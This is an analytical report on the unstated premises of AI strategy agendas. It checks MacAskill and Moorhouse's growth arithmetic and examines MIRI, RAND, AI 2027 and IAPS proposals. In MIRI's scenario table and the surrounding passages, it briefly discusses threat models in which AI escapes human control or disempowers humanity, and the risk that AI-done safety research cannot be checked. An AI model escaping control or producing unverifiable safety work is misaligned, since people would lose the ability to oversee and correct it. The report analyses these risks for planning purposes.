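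Neither version gives percentages for these words, and the ambiguity grows when one claim builds on another. A funder could reasonably take "likely" to mean 60% or 85%. If it means 60%, both for parity within two decades and for a century of progress in the decade after it, the chance of both is 36%. If it means 85%, the chance of both is 72%.

### The decade after parity

How much AI research effort would grow once it had caught up depends largely on whether a software feedback loop takes hold, in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would make progress accelerate. This acceleration requires the ratio r in Shah and colleagues' software model to stay above 1 over many doublings. Most inventions don't meet this condition. When Xerox released a successful office copier in 1959, its engineers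 could work slightly faster on the next one, but the effect died out almost at once.

Roughly even is a fair reading of the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, which don't settle the matter. The unusual feature of the argument is that it doesn't require the loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse work out one scenario with it and one without:

| Yearly growth in the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
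|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | None | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running AI | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| Total growth in AI research effort | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, there is no feedback loop, a shortage of electrical power has stopped training runs from growing, and other improvements have slowed by about 30%. In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches parity soon, while training runs can still grow much larger, and the feedback loop occurs.

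The table's arithmetic is correct. Multiplying 2.5 by 2 gives 5, and growing fivefold each year for ten years gives a total increase of about 9.8 million times. Multiplying 2 by 5 by 2.5 gives 25, and growing 25-fold each year for ten years gives a total increase of about 95 trillion times.

A few pages later, MacAskill and Moorhouse contradict the table's conservative column. They write that AI research capability would grow ten billion-fold even if computing power stops scaling and algorithms improve somewhat more slowly, but the table gives ten million-fold for the same conditions. The June 2025 version contains both figures, and so did the website in August 2026. Ten million-fold follows from the stated growth rates, so it is the better figure to use. In their separate estimate for the coming decade, the table for a scenario with a feedback loop also gives a total ten times higher than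 the paragraph above it does.

### From research effort to a century in a decade

More research effort does not produce proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with the equation that Shah and colleagues used for AI software, applied to technology as a whole. If A is the level of technology and S is total research effort, then:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. "A century in a decade" therefore means ten years of progress at ten times that pace.

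To multiply the pace by ten at once, S must rise by a factor of 10^(1÷0.75), or about 21.5. To hold the new pace, S must then grow ten times as fast as before, by 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. The product is roughly 620, which is the source of the required 600-fold rise. The claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort is unrelated, and the similar number is a coincidence. If effort instead rises steadily from parity, it has to double every year, growing about a thousand-fold over the decade.

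The conservative scenario provides a ten million-fold increase, which the June 2025 version calculates would yield more than three hundred years of progress. Its main text acknowledges that research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials on people. A footnote estimates the effect of these limits by treating research effort as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, and holding the physical part fixed.

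The table below extends the check to slower growth. Its figures come from solving the equation with MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, assuming that total research effort at parity is twice the human effort.

| Yearly growth of AI research effort after parity | Years of progress in a decade, if only thinking matters | Years of progress if physical resources stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 25x (aggressive) | 680 | 440 |
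| 5x (conservative) | 300 | 180 |
| 3.2x (conservative, with the less favourable link between training and running costs) | 190 | 115 |
| 2.2x (half as many doublings as the conservative scenario) | 120 | 70 |

The mistaken ten billion-fold figure is harmless, since a ten million-fold increase is enough even with physical resources held fixed. But the safety margin is much smaller than the paper's phrase "orders of magnitude" suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI effort could grow less than half as fast as in their conservative scenario and still deliver a century of progress. That is about right if progress depends only on thinking. If it also depends on laboratories and equipment, and their supply stays fixed, AI would deliver about 70 years of progress.

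They give several reasons to expect that physical limits would matter less than this. Progress is an average, so enormous advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for stagnation in particle physics. Researchers could also re-use existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most informative experiments. The rewards for building more laboratories would also be very large. These points are plausible, but none includes an estimate. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the claim about averages has a weakness. When a sector becomes very productive, people may spend less on it, so it counts for less in the average. Agriculture, for example, employed the largest share of American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of national output.

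The most damaging published objection comes from the economist Phil Trammell, and MacAskill and Moorhouse report it themselves, in another footnote. Their equation assumes that multiplying research effort by a given factor always multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. Trammell pointed out that the most easily divided research might run out first, until extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. A better formula might then be:

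growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Under this formula, each tenfold rise in effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress. If the formula matches the original model at today's level of effort, a ten-million-fold rise lifts growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, thirteen times the current pace and a little above the tenfold target. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that in this case their conclusion "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find.

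Their case is weaker than that suggests, because the 19.6% applies only at the end of the decade. The pace over the ten years averages about seven times the current one, which gives about 70 years of progress. The aggressive scenario gives about 130. If ideas also get harder to find at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, the totals fall to about 35 and 50 years. On these assumptions, even a software feedback loop would not produce a century of progress in a decade.

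Nobody can yet tell which formula is right. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a 20-fold range but give completely different answers at ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite a sceptical paper by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. They reply that the paper mostly models AI that cannot replace human researchers, and that it contains a calculation error. The first reply is fair, but it depends on AI reaching parity in the demanding sense, which is itself disputed.

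Even so, Trammell's formula implies much faster progress than usual. Thirty-five years of progress in a decade would be like the progress from 1990 to 2025 happening by 2000. To dismiss the whole agenda, a sceptic needs a stronger argument than that the decade would bring less than a hundred years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion applies to a decade that begins soon after parity, not necessarily in 2025, and assumes a default path with no collective agreement to slow AI down.

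### Which proposals survive a rejected step

The growth argument does not by itself justify acting now, because people could leave most problems to the very capable AI it predicts. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting is sometimes right. They see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology today, since it will probably come late, and little point in spending more on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. They want early work on problems that arrive before AI can help and on problems that must be solved by a deadline.

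Forethought's clearest example of a deadline is the one for an agreement to share power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could sign such a deal while neither knows who will build superintelligence first, but afterward the winner would have no reason to sign.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't sort their proposals by the steps those proposals depend on. Their reasons allow a reader to do it:

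| Step that a reader rejects | Proposals that keep most of their value | Proposals that lose most of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches human researchers within two decades | Secure AI tools for officials, AI fact-checkers and forecasters, rules on mining asteroids | Organising AI researchers to bargain before AI replaces them |
| A software feedback loop is about as likely as not | Nearly all | Speeding up algorithms now to shorten a later loop |
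| Research effort turns into a century of progress in a decade | Limits on any one group's control of automated armies, standards for how AI behaves, research on the rights of digital minds | Limits on missions to other stars, measures to slow the fastest years |
| Very capable AI cannot solve these problems later | Work with early deadlines, such as power-sharing agreements | Most early planning for late technologies |

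The proposals in the first row survive because they address present problems. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a British or American civil servant who works on sensitive matters can't easily use AI models that are available to the general public. Fixing that would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Rules on resources in space have a timetable that doesn't depend on AI progress, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027 and the last important treaty had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. By contrast, the proposal to organise researchers into what they call a "union of concerned computer scientists" depends on AI researchers being about to lose their bargaining power, and someone who expects them to keep it for 40 years has no reason to hurry.

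The proposal to speed up algorithmic progress carries a risk that the others don't. It is meant to use up the easy software improvements now, so that a later feedback loop has less room to run and the most dangerous period is slower. If there is no such loop, the policy brings powerful AI closer and leaves everyone less time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend their programme by comparing it with home insurance, arguing that much of the preparation would be a small loss if it proved unnecessary. That comparison works for training officials or developing a few experts on each problem, but not for speeding up algorithmic progress, which does the most harm if there is no feedback loop.

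Even someone who doubts the premise could accept some of their other suggestions, because these take effect only if it comes true. Governments could agree to restrict claims on resources in space once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. They could also define the start of the explosion in advance, for example as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

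The problems in the third row remain for a different reason. They follow from AI having certain abilities, and the growth argument mainly affects how little time people would have to deal with them. A dictator with a loyal army of drones needs only AI that can follow orders well enough to replace soldiers, not a century of scientific progress. Whether an AI system has interests of its own doesn't depend on how fast physics advances either.

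A reader might also accept every step about growth and still reject most of the proposals. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat an AI takeover as one serious danger among many and leave detailed discussion of it to others. Almost everything else they propose assumes that people will still be in charge after the intelligence explosion, to honour treaties, grant rights and share resources. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI would almost certainly escape human control will see those proposals as useful only in the unlikely case that it doesn't, and will want to prevent the explosion rather than prepare for it. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, come close to this view.

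## Agendas written for several scenarios: MIRI's technical governance team and RAND

Researchers can describe several scenarios and list the questions that matter in each, instead of arguing for one course of events as MacAskill and Moorhouse did. Readers can then see what the researchers are unsure about by comparing the scenarios, but an assumption that all the scenarios share is much easier to miss.

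Suppose the emergency plan had four versions, one for each combination of a friendly or hostile rival abroad and a cooperative or uncooperative company at home. If AI takes over AI research in 2028 in all four, none would suit an official who expects that to happen in 2050.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher sort about 400 research questions mainly by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate the danger of each scenario. In their table, loss of control means that AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, and lock-in means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

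| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
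| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The pace of AI progress differs between these scenarios, but only because governments act differently. A Halt could last for decades, and a credible threat of sabotage would also keep progress slow. All four start from the same forecast of what AI developers will achieve if nobody stops them. Barnett and Scher give that forecast in several forms:

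| Where | What AI will be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Substantially outperform human experts in all cognitive domains | "Soon" |
| Start of the executive summary | Exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks | "Very soon" |
| End of the executive summary | Be smarter than the smartest humans | Possibly the 2020s or 2030s |
| Background claims | Pose catastrophic risks | Likely in the coming years or decades, potentially the 2020s |
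| Appendix on disagreements | Pose catastrophic risks | Likely within years to decades, not centuries |

None of these statements includes a probability. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 could accept the last one and reject the second. The milestones also differ. AI might well be able to help terrorists make a biological weapon long before it exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

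Barnett and Scher support "very soon" by pointing out that the leading AI companies are aiming for such systems and that many experts expect them to succeed within a few years. They cite Todd's review of expert forecasts and *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* shows that some informed people expected very capable AI within about six years, but not why a reader should side with them against forecasters who give much later dates, such as Erdil. MIRI left "very soon" out of the slightly edited executive summary on its blog but kept the sentence about experts, which is easier to defend.

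The vagueness matters because Barnett and Scher call for urgent action. If governments needed ten years to build an Off Switch, they would already be too late for dangerous AI in 2028, but could wait until the 2040s if it were coming in 2060. Barnett and Scher's partial answer is that making advanced AI safe may take decades of research, which would be a reason to start early even if AI will not become dangerous until 2050. Their case for urgency therefore depends on their view of how hard the safety problem is as well as on their timeline. They acknowledge that they don't argue for that view thoroughly and refer readers to other work.

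### Where the shared forecast affects the scenarios

The appendix also covers takeoff, which Barnett and Scher believe will take AI from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and potentially much faster. The Threat of Sabotage scenario depends heavily on how fast this happens.

Sabotage can deter a country only if its rivals can notice a dangerous project and stop it before it gives that country a decisive advantage. Suppose that noticing takes three months, deciding what to do takes another three, and carrying out the sabotage takes two. "Less than a decade" could mean that the project needs six years to produce that advantage, which gives rivals plenty of time, or six months, which makes them two months too late.

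Barnett and Scher recognise that stability depends on this race, and they ask how long various forbidden activities would take. To make the regime more stable, they propose measures such as letting countries monitor each other and dismantling data centres so that cheating takes longer. A RAND analyst is more pessimistic in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that a country able to reach superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack. The analyst adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This second objection would hold even if AI advanced slowly.

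The verdict on Light-Touch also depends on the shared forecast. Barnett and Scher call this scenario untenable because they expect private companies to build AI that could, for example, design new weapons of mass destruction, which governments would be unlikely to leave alone. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful but limited office tool for 30 years has no reason to think governments will need to take over. That reader would probably consider Light-Touch by far the most likely scenario and want much more research on it than Barnett and Scher propose.

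They consider a stall in AI progress only in a list of ways the US National Project could fail. Alongside war and loss of control, the list includes AI systems that do research but improve AI too little to keep progress going, and a failure of current methods to reach human-level intelligence. A stall would be a failure for a government that has staked its strategy on superintelligence, but good news for everyone worried about extinction, because the main danger would recede.

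A fifth scenario, in which progress stalls for 20 years, would have shown readers which of the 400 questions would still matter. Questions about keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons probably would, because AI might already be capable enough to help them. Designing a decades-long moratorium would be much less urgent.

Barnett and Scher mark their most important questions with the scenarios in which the answers would help. They mark one question, how to design an emergency response plan for AI companies and the US government, as useful in all four. A funder can therefore expect an answer to be useful despite uncertainty about what governments will do, but cannot tell from the marks how useful it would be if AI advances slowly, because no scenario covers that case.

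### How MIRI's team declares its preference

Barnett and Scher are open about which scenario they favour, so readers can tell that their ranking of research questions is not neutral. They say in the abstract that they want an Off Switch leading to a Halt, state in bold that their agenda focuses mainly on this scenario, and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". They also say that the agenda represents the views of their team, not of MIRI as a whole.

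They also explain the ranking, which combines how likely each scenario is with how far research in that scenario would reduce catastrophic risk. The method is sensible, but they give no figure for either part. They write elsewhere that political will for a Halt is currently insufficient, but a reader can't tell whether they think a Halt has a 2% or a 30% chance of happening.

The favourable ratings for the Halt appear to describe one that countries have achieved and maintained, with the difficulty of getting there listed separately as a drawback. A government that pursued a Halt and failed might end up in any of the other scenarios in the table. The low rating for risk of war, for example, is a reason to want a Halt, but it doesn't cover the risk of trying for one.

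The appendix is the best part of the disclosure. Besides timelines and takeoff, it lists the assumptions that a Halt is politically and technically feasible, that defensive technology will often fail against AI-enabled weapons, and that whoever wins a race to superintelligence will probably lose control of it. Barnett and Scher write that their predictions and plans would change if these proved substantially wrong but, unlike Shah and colleagues, do not say how. Some of the changes are fairly easy to work out. For instance, if making AI safe proved easy, a national project would carry much less risk of losing control, though the risk of war would remain. The effect of a slower timeline is harder to guess, because it would alter all four scenarios at once.

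### RAND's premise that AGI is possible

RAND's researchers, by contrast, declined to forecast a date. In December 2023 RAND started an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, centered on how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. They acknowledge that timelines, technical paradigms and implications are uncertain, but accept AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as "a technically credible possibility".

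They accept it because, if the United States assumed that AGI was impossible and turned out to be wrong, it would have no ideas ready when AGI arrived, "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives". This argument works even if the probability of AGI is small. If preparation costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, it is worth the money when the chance of needing it is above 0.1%, so a sceptic who gives AGI a 2% chance should agree to pay. For a modest research programme, then, treating arrival as uncertain removes the need for a timeline.

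But it doesn't help a manager decide what the programme should study. In March 2025 Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented part of the programme's answer to a Senate subcommittee. Mitre drew the testimony from a paper that he had written with Predd under the same title. When Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced a talk on the paper, the announcement called AGI plausible and its pace "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty". The problems themselves are less neutral, because they need different things to be true:

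| Problem | What has to happen for it to arise |
|---|---|
| A country suddenly gains a decisive "wonder weapon" | AI advances quickly, and one country is well ahead |
| AI shifts the balance of economic and military power | AI spreads widely, though this could take decades |
| AI helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction | AI becomes good at this one subject, with or without AGI |
| AI acts as an independent player in world affairs | AI becomes highly autonomous, at any date |
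| The race for AGI makes the world unstable | Governments believe that AGI is near, even if they are wrong |

The first problem depends on the strongest assumption about speed. The Washington Times (2025) reported Mitre's warning that AGI might give a country a large first-mover advantage through the "sudden emergence" of such a weapon. If AI's military uses improved gradually and several countries kept pace, there would be no sudden emergence and little advantage in moving first. The fifth problem depends on almost no assumptions about AI itself, because two countries could come to the brink of war over a technology that neither would build for another 50 years.

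A manager with ten analysts has to divide them among these problems, and the division depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance might assign one analyst to wonder weapons and several to the slow shift in power, while someone who gives it a 50% chance might do the opposite. Mitre and Predd could leave the date open without affecting much, but they need at least a rough view of takeoff speed to choose which problems to study.

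Mitre's opening question to the senators shows how easily an example can suggest that view. He asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans, "at the touch of a button". The question is a good way to get a senator's attention, and he didn't claim that this would happen. But a senator who remembers it will imagine an announcement without warning. If the company had offered the equivalent of a thousand average programmers a year before the announcement and 50,000 good ones six months before, the government would have had time to prepare, and the question would be much easier to answer.

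### Uncertainty in RAND's later work

RAND's later publications keep the date open but differ in how much else they assume. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that the government should plan for a geopolitical crisis caused by AI. They note that presidents rarely choose their crises, citing the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These examples support planning for surprises, but they all forced leaders to respond quickly, so they fit a sudden AI crisis better than a slow one.

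"Assume the worst" is also less neutral than it seems, because people disagree about which outcome is worst. If it is China building superintelligence first, the United States should probably move faster, but moving faster makes it more likely that nobody can control superintelligence, which others consider the worst outcome.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises start with a crisis. Participants play senior officials who advise the president, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. This format suits its purpose, because people learn little about crisis management from a scenario with no crisis. But exercises designed this way will naturally show that officials need more warning and faster decisions, whatever the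 real chance of such a crisis, so they are not evidence that a sudden takeoff is likely.

Another report by RAND researchers explores eight long-run outcomes after AGI. The scenarios depend on whether AGI development and ownership are centralised or spread among many actors, and on several other assumptions. They cover a wide range of political outcomes but, like MIRI's four scenarios, they all assume that AGI arrives. This is reasonable for a report on the consequences of AGI, and the title makes the condition obvious.

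Frelinger and Mueller (2026) made the most determined attempt to avoid the premise in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster on the path to AGI "regardless of the course it takes". Under this strategy, it would try neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. They think the race is dangerous because countries expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

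Their strategy assumes a limit on the speed of takeoff, though not a date for AGI. A country can withstand a rival's progress only if its defences can keep up with the rival's new weapons. If superintelligence could disable every defence within weeks of being built, resilience would fail, and the United States might wish it had tried to win the race or stop it. Barnett and Scher think this danger is real enough to justify a Halt. The two proposals differ largely over how decisive a sudden lead would be and whether people could control the system that provided it. For readers choosing between them, each pair's views on those questions matter more than when AGI will arrive.

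RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes its aim as building "analytic common ground" that gets past arguments over definitions to real-world implications. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies. This approach can save a lot of time when people agree on what to do, but it won't work when the implications depend on the definition, as they do for a ministry preparing for unemployment.

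### What opponents recommended together

Two groups with opposing views tested how much they could agree on without a shared premise. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes their explanation that even electricity and the internet count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. *AI 2027*, published the same month, predicts almost the opposite. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls the disagreement "paradigmatic", predicts that AI will start a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and refers readers to separate forecasts for its reasoning on timelines and takeoff.

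Averaging the two sides' forecasts can't settle their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, until 2075 or later. One *AI 2027* author had a median of 2033 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. The midpoint between 2033 and 2075 is 2054, which neither side has reason to believe. The guide to AI as Normal Technology on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

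They had more success when they discussed the next few years and what governments should do. In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the authors together and wrote a first draft for them to revise. The magazine Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), that November.

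The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. Their disagreement about AI's effects on the world therefore narrows to when and how strong AGI might arrive.

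They also agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests, including the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the third version of that test under its standard conditions, and 99.9% with a set-up that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both sides had expected this, so it doesn't favor the *AI 2027* side. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that high scores wouldn't show that the underlying jobs were easy to automate.

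Both sides also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. A year later, that side had largely abandoned the prediction. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, including two *AI 2027* authors, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The shared recommendations have lasted better, because most of them make sense with either timeline. The authors want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and the law to give whistleblowers more protection. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology. On four other recommendations they agree about the action but expect different things from it:

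| Shared recommendation | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for research on aligning AI with human values | Extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will fail against superhuman AI | Helpful, alongside other ways of controlling AI |
| Keep current AI out of control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | It may make sense to hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that AI is safe | People will still have the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it |
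| Spread useful AI through the economy | Far more powerful AI will soon follow | Adoption will set the pace, as it did with earlier technologies |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Expect automated research to cause rapid gains | Expect limits outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data |

A government could adopt all of these measures without deciding who is right, but it would have to decide as soon as it set a budget. If it had $100 million to spend on making AI safer, *AI 2027* would presumably favour putting most of it into alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor might prefer to spend more on defences outside the AI system, such as better computer security. The list also omits a Halt, an Off Switch and any deliberate slowdown. Opponents can easily agree on inexpensive measures that help in both futures, so a list of agreements will tend to leave out costly measures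 that make sense in only one. Barnett and Scher's main request is such a measure, so a funder can't judge it by asking what everyone supports.

The joint piece is clearest about what would prove someone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI arrives within the next decade. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

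The authors were less precise about the earliest evidence. They all predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because the parts not yet automated would hold it back. They did not say whether a doubling would count as dramatic, so each side can claim that METR's November report on Anthropic supports its view.

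## Finding the premises an agenda leaves unstated

Many AI policy papers recommend what an agency or company should do about a problem without mentioning when advanced AI will arrive. These recommendations still make sense only in some futures, and a reader can usually work backwards from them to find out which ones.

### Five questions and two tests

Take the proposal to recruit and train a hundred engineers for a regulator, and suppose its author never mentions timelines. Five questions help to find out what the proposal needs:

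1. How long does it need to take effect? The full team is ready in January 2033, so anything the proposal depends on has to hold until then.
2. What AI capabilities does it presuppose? Models must be dangerous enough to be worth examining, but not so advanced that human engineers can't make sense of them.
3. Which actors and laws does it take as fixed? The regulator must have the legal power to inspect models, and the companies that build the most capable ones must be within its reach.
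4. What does it expect later AI to do? Nothing, since the author assumes that people will do the examining.
5. What development would make it pointless? AI could learn to do the engineers' job, or become impossible for any human team to oversee, before 2033.

The answers produce more assumptions than anyone could check, including minor ones such as the regulator keeping its office lease. Assumption-Based Planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND for the US Army, narrows them down with two tests. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a substantial change in the plan. It is vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the planning period, which here runs to 2033. The assumption about the lease is vulnerable but not load-bearing, because the regulator could move. The assumption that the regulator will still exist is load-bearing but not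 very vulnerable, because governments rarely abolish regulators. The assumption that AI won't overtake the engineers before 2033 is both load-bearing and vulnerable, so a funder should write it down.

The funder should write the unstated premise in the weakest form that still supports the proposal. If the complete team would be worth three times its cost, the proposal needs only a one-in-three chance that AI won't overtake the engineers first. The invented distribution from earlier in this report gives a 40% chance that AI takes over AI research after 2032. If that milestone is a fair stand-in for AI overtaking the engineers, the proposal is worth funding even though it will probably come too late. Its author therefore doesn't have to expect slow progress to make the proposal.

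### IAPS on steering automated research

*Differential Automation*, an IAPS report, is a harder case because its subject is the speed of AI progress. In a two-sentence summary, IAPS writes that companies are increasingly automating research and development, "compressing timelines for the implementation of necessary safeguards". To manage the risks of fully automated AI research, which it also calls recursive self-improvement, IAPS proposes directing "an effective share" of the research done with frontier models to security-critical work. The summary therefore names a milestone and describes progress towards it as speeding up, but gives no date. Few two-sentence summaries would, and the full report is the place to look for one.

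How long the strategy takes depends on who carries it out. A company could reassign its AI agents within weeks, while a law requiring companies to do so might take years. Making AI useful for security research could also take a while, because somebody has to write the tests for judging its work.

The strategy assumes that AI can already do some of this research. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a LessWrong post, suggests that AI can already run many safety procedures that people have designed, but is much more sceptical that current AI can automate the research itself, including coming up with ideas. If that is right, companies could begin steering today, but most of the benefit would come only with better models.

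The strategy depends on the companies that own frontier models agreeing to give up some progress on capabilities, or on someone being able to make them. Someone also has to tell security research apart from capabilities research, which could be difficult because a tool that finds errors in code helps with both.

The strategy relies heavily on later AI. As automation advances, AI will do more of the security research and people will check less of it. If Lifland and colleagues are right that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, a company could direct half its AI effort to security and still get work it can't trust.

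Several developments could make the strategy pointless. Automation might stall, or the last stage might pass so quickly that the steered research has no time to produce anything. Companies might also spend enough on security without anyone asking them to. Applying the two tests over an assumed planning period of three years gives the following:

| Assumption | Is it load-bearing? | Could it fail within three years? |
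|---|---|---|
| AI will do a growing share of AI research | Partly, because steering today's tools would still help a little | Yes, if progress stalls |
| Without intervention, security research will fall behind | Yes, because otherwise nobody needs to steer | Yes, if companies come to fear attacks on their own systems |
| People can tell whether AI has done the security work well | Yes | Yes, and most easily when AI does nearly all the research |
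| Companies will accept the cost, or governments will impose it | Yes | Yes, if competition gets fiercer |
| There is time to use the results before AI research is fully automated | Yes | Yes, if takeoff is very fast |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports both the strategy that assumes AI will do more of the research and the critics of that strategy. The company reports that it is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI. It calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" but thinks it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

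None of the five assumptions is a date. The strategy depends on the order of events, and someone who expects full automation in 2040 could support it as readily as someone who expects it in 2028. A funder could write down the recovered premise like this:

> For at least several months before AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be able to do security research that people can check. Unless somebody intervenes, companies will use AI too little for this research.

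The second sentence of that premise determines how large an "effective share" is. Suppose a company gives 10% of its research effort to safety and 90% to capabilities. AI then makes safety research twice as productive and capabilities research ten times as productive. To keep the output of the two in the same proportion as before, the company has to raise safety's share of effort to about 36%. If AI speeds up both tenfold, 10% is still enough.

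*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer signals of success and relies more on engineering than on new insights. One of its recommendations is that companies give safety researchers special access to their tools. The post also discloses, in two sentences, that the author spent about a week on the question and that readers should take the conclusions lightly. Muehlhauser asks for this kind of disclosure.

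### Chips, crises and IAPS's mission

The premises behind IAPS's work on export controls are quite different. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes ways to check where American AI chips end up. IAPS says these could be "active within a year", which answers the question about time. The proposal's only premise about future AI is that computing power will still matter, and it doesn't rely on later AI systems. It also depends on the United States keeping its export controls and China still wanting American chips.

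China might eventually make good enough chips of its own, a possibility Ord mentioned for 2035, so the planning period matters. The assumption that China wants American chips looks fairly safe over three years, but over ten years an agenda would depend on it even though it could prove false.

A more urgent problem is the easily missed assumption that whoever holds a chip controls its use. In the summary of another report, IAPS writes that Chinese developers already rent large amounts of advanced American computing power from cloud companies outside China. Location checks would find those chips where they should be. IAPS proposes a separate rule for cloud computing, so its researchers know about the gap. But a funder who read only the verification paper could overestimate what verification would achieve, regardless of their views on timelines.

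The timeline premise is easier to recover from another IAPS report, on "surge capacity". IAPS argues that the US government lacks enough AI security specialists and can't bring in outside experts "at the speeds a crisis demands". A government that expected AI's dangers to grow slowly could recruit permanent staff through its normal procedures, as the regulator does in the staffing proposal. Preparing to bring people in quickly makes sense if trouble could arrive faster than the government can normally hire. This is only weak evidence of an assumption about takeoff, because terrorists or hostile states could also cause a sudden crisis with AI that improves slowly.

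IAPS's descriptions of itself are more cautious than some of its commentary. Its website says it addresses AI "from today's most advanced models to potential AGI and superintelligence". But when IAPS introduced its researchers' reactions to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it wrote that AI "continues to accelerate towards very powerful artificial general intelligence". A funder who doubts that AGI will ever arrive could accept "potential AGI" but not the claim that AI is accelerating towards it. Both are passing remarks, and readers shouldn't treat either as a considered forecast.

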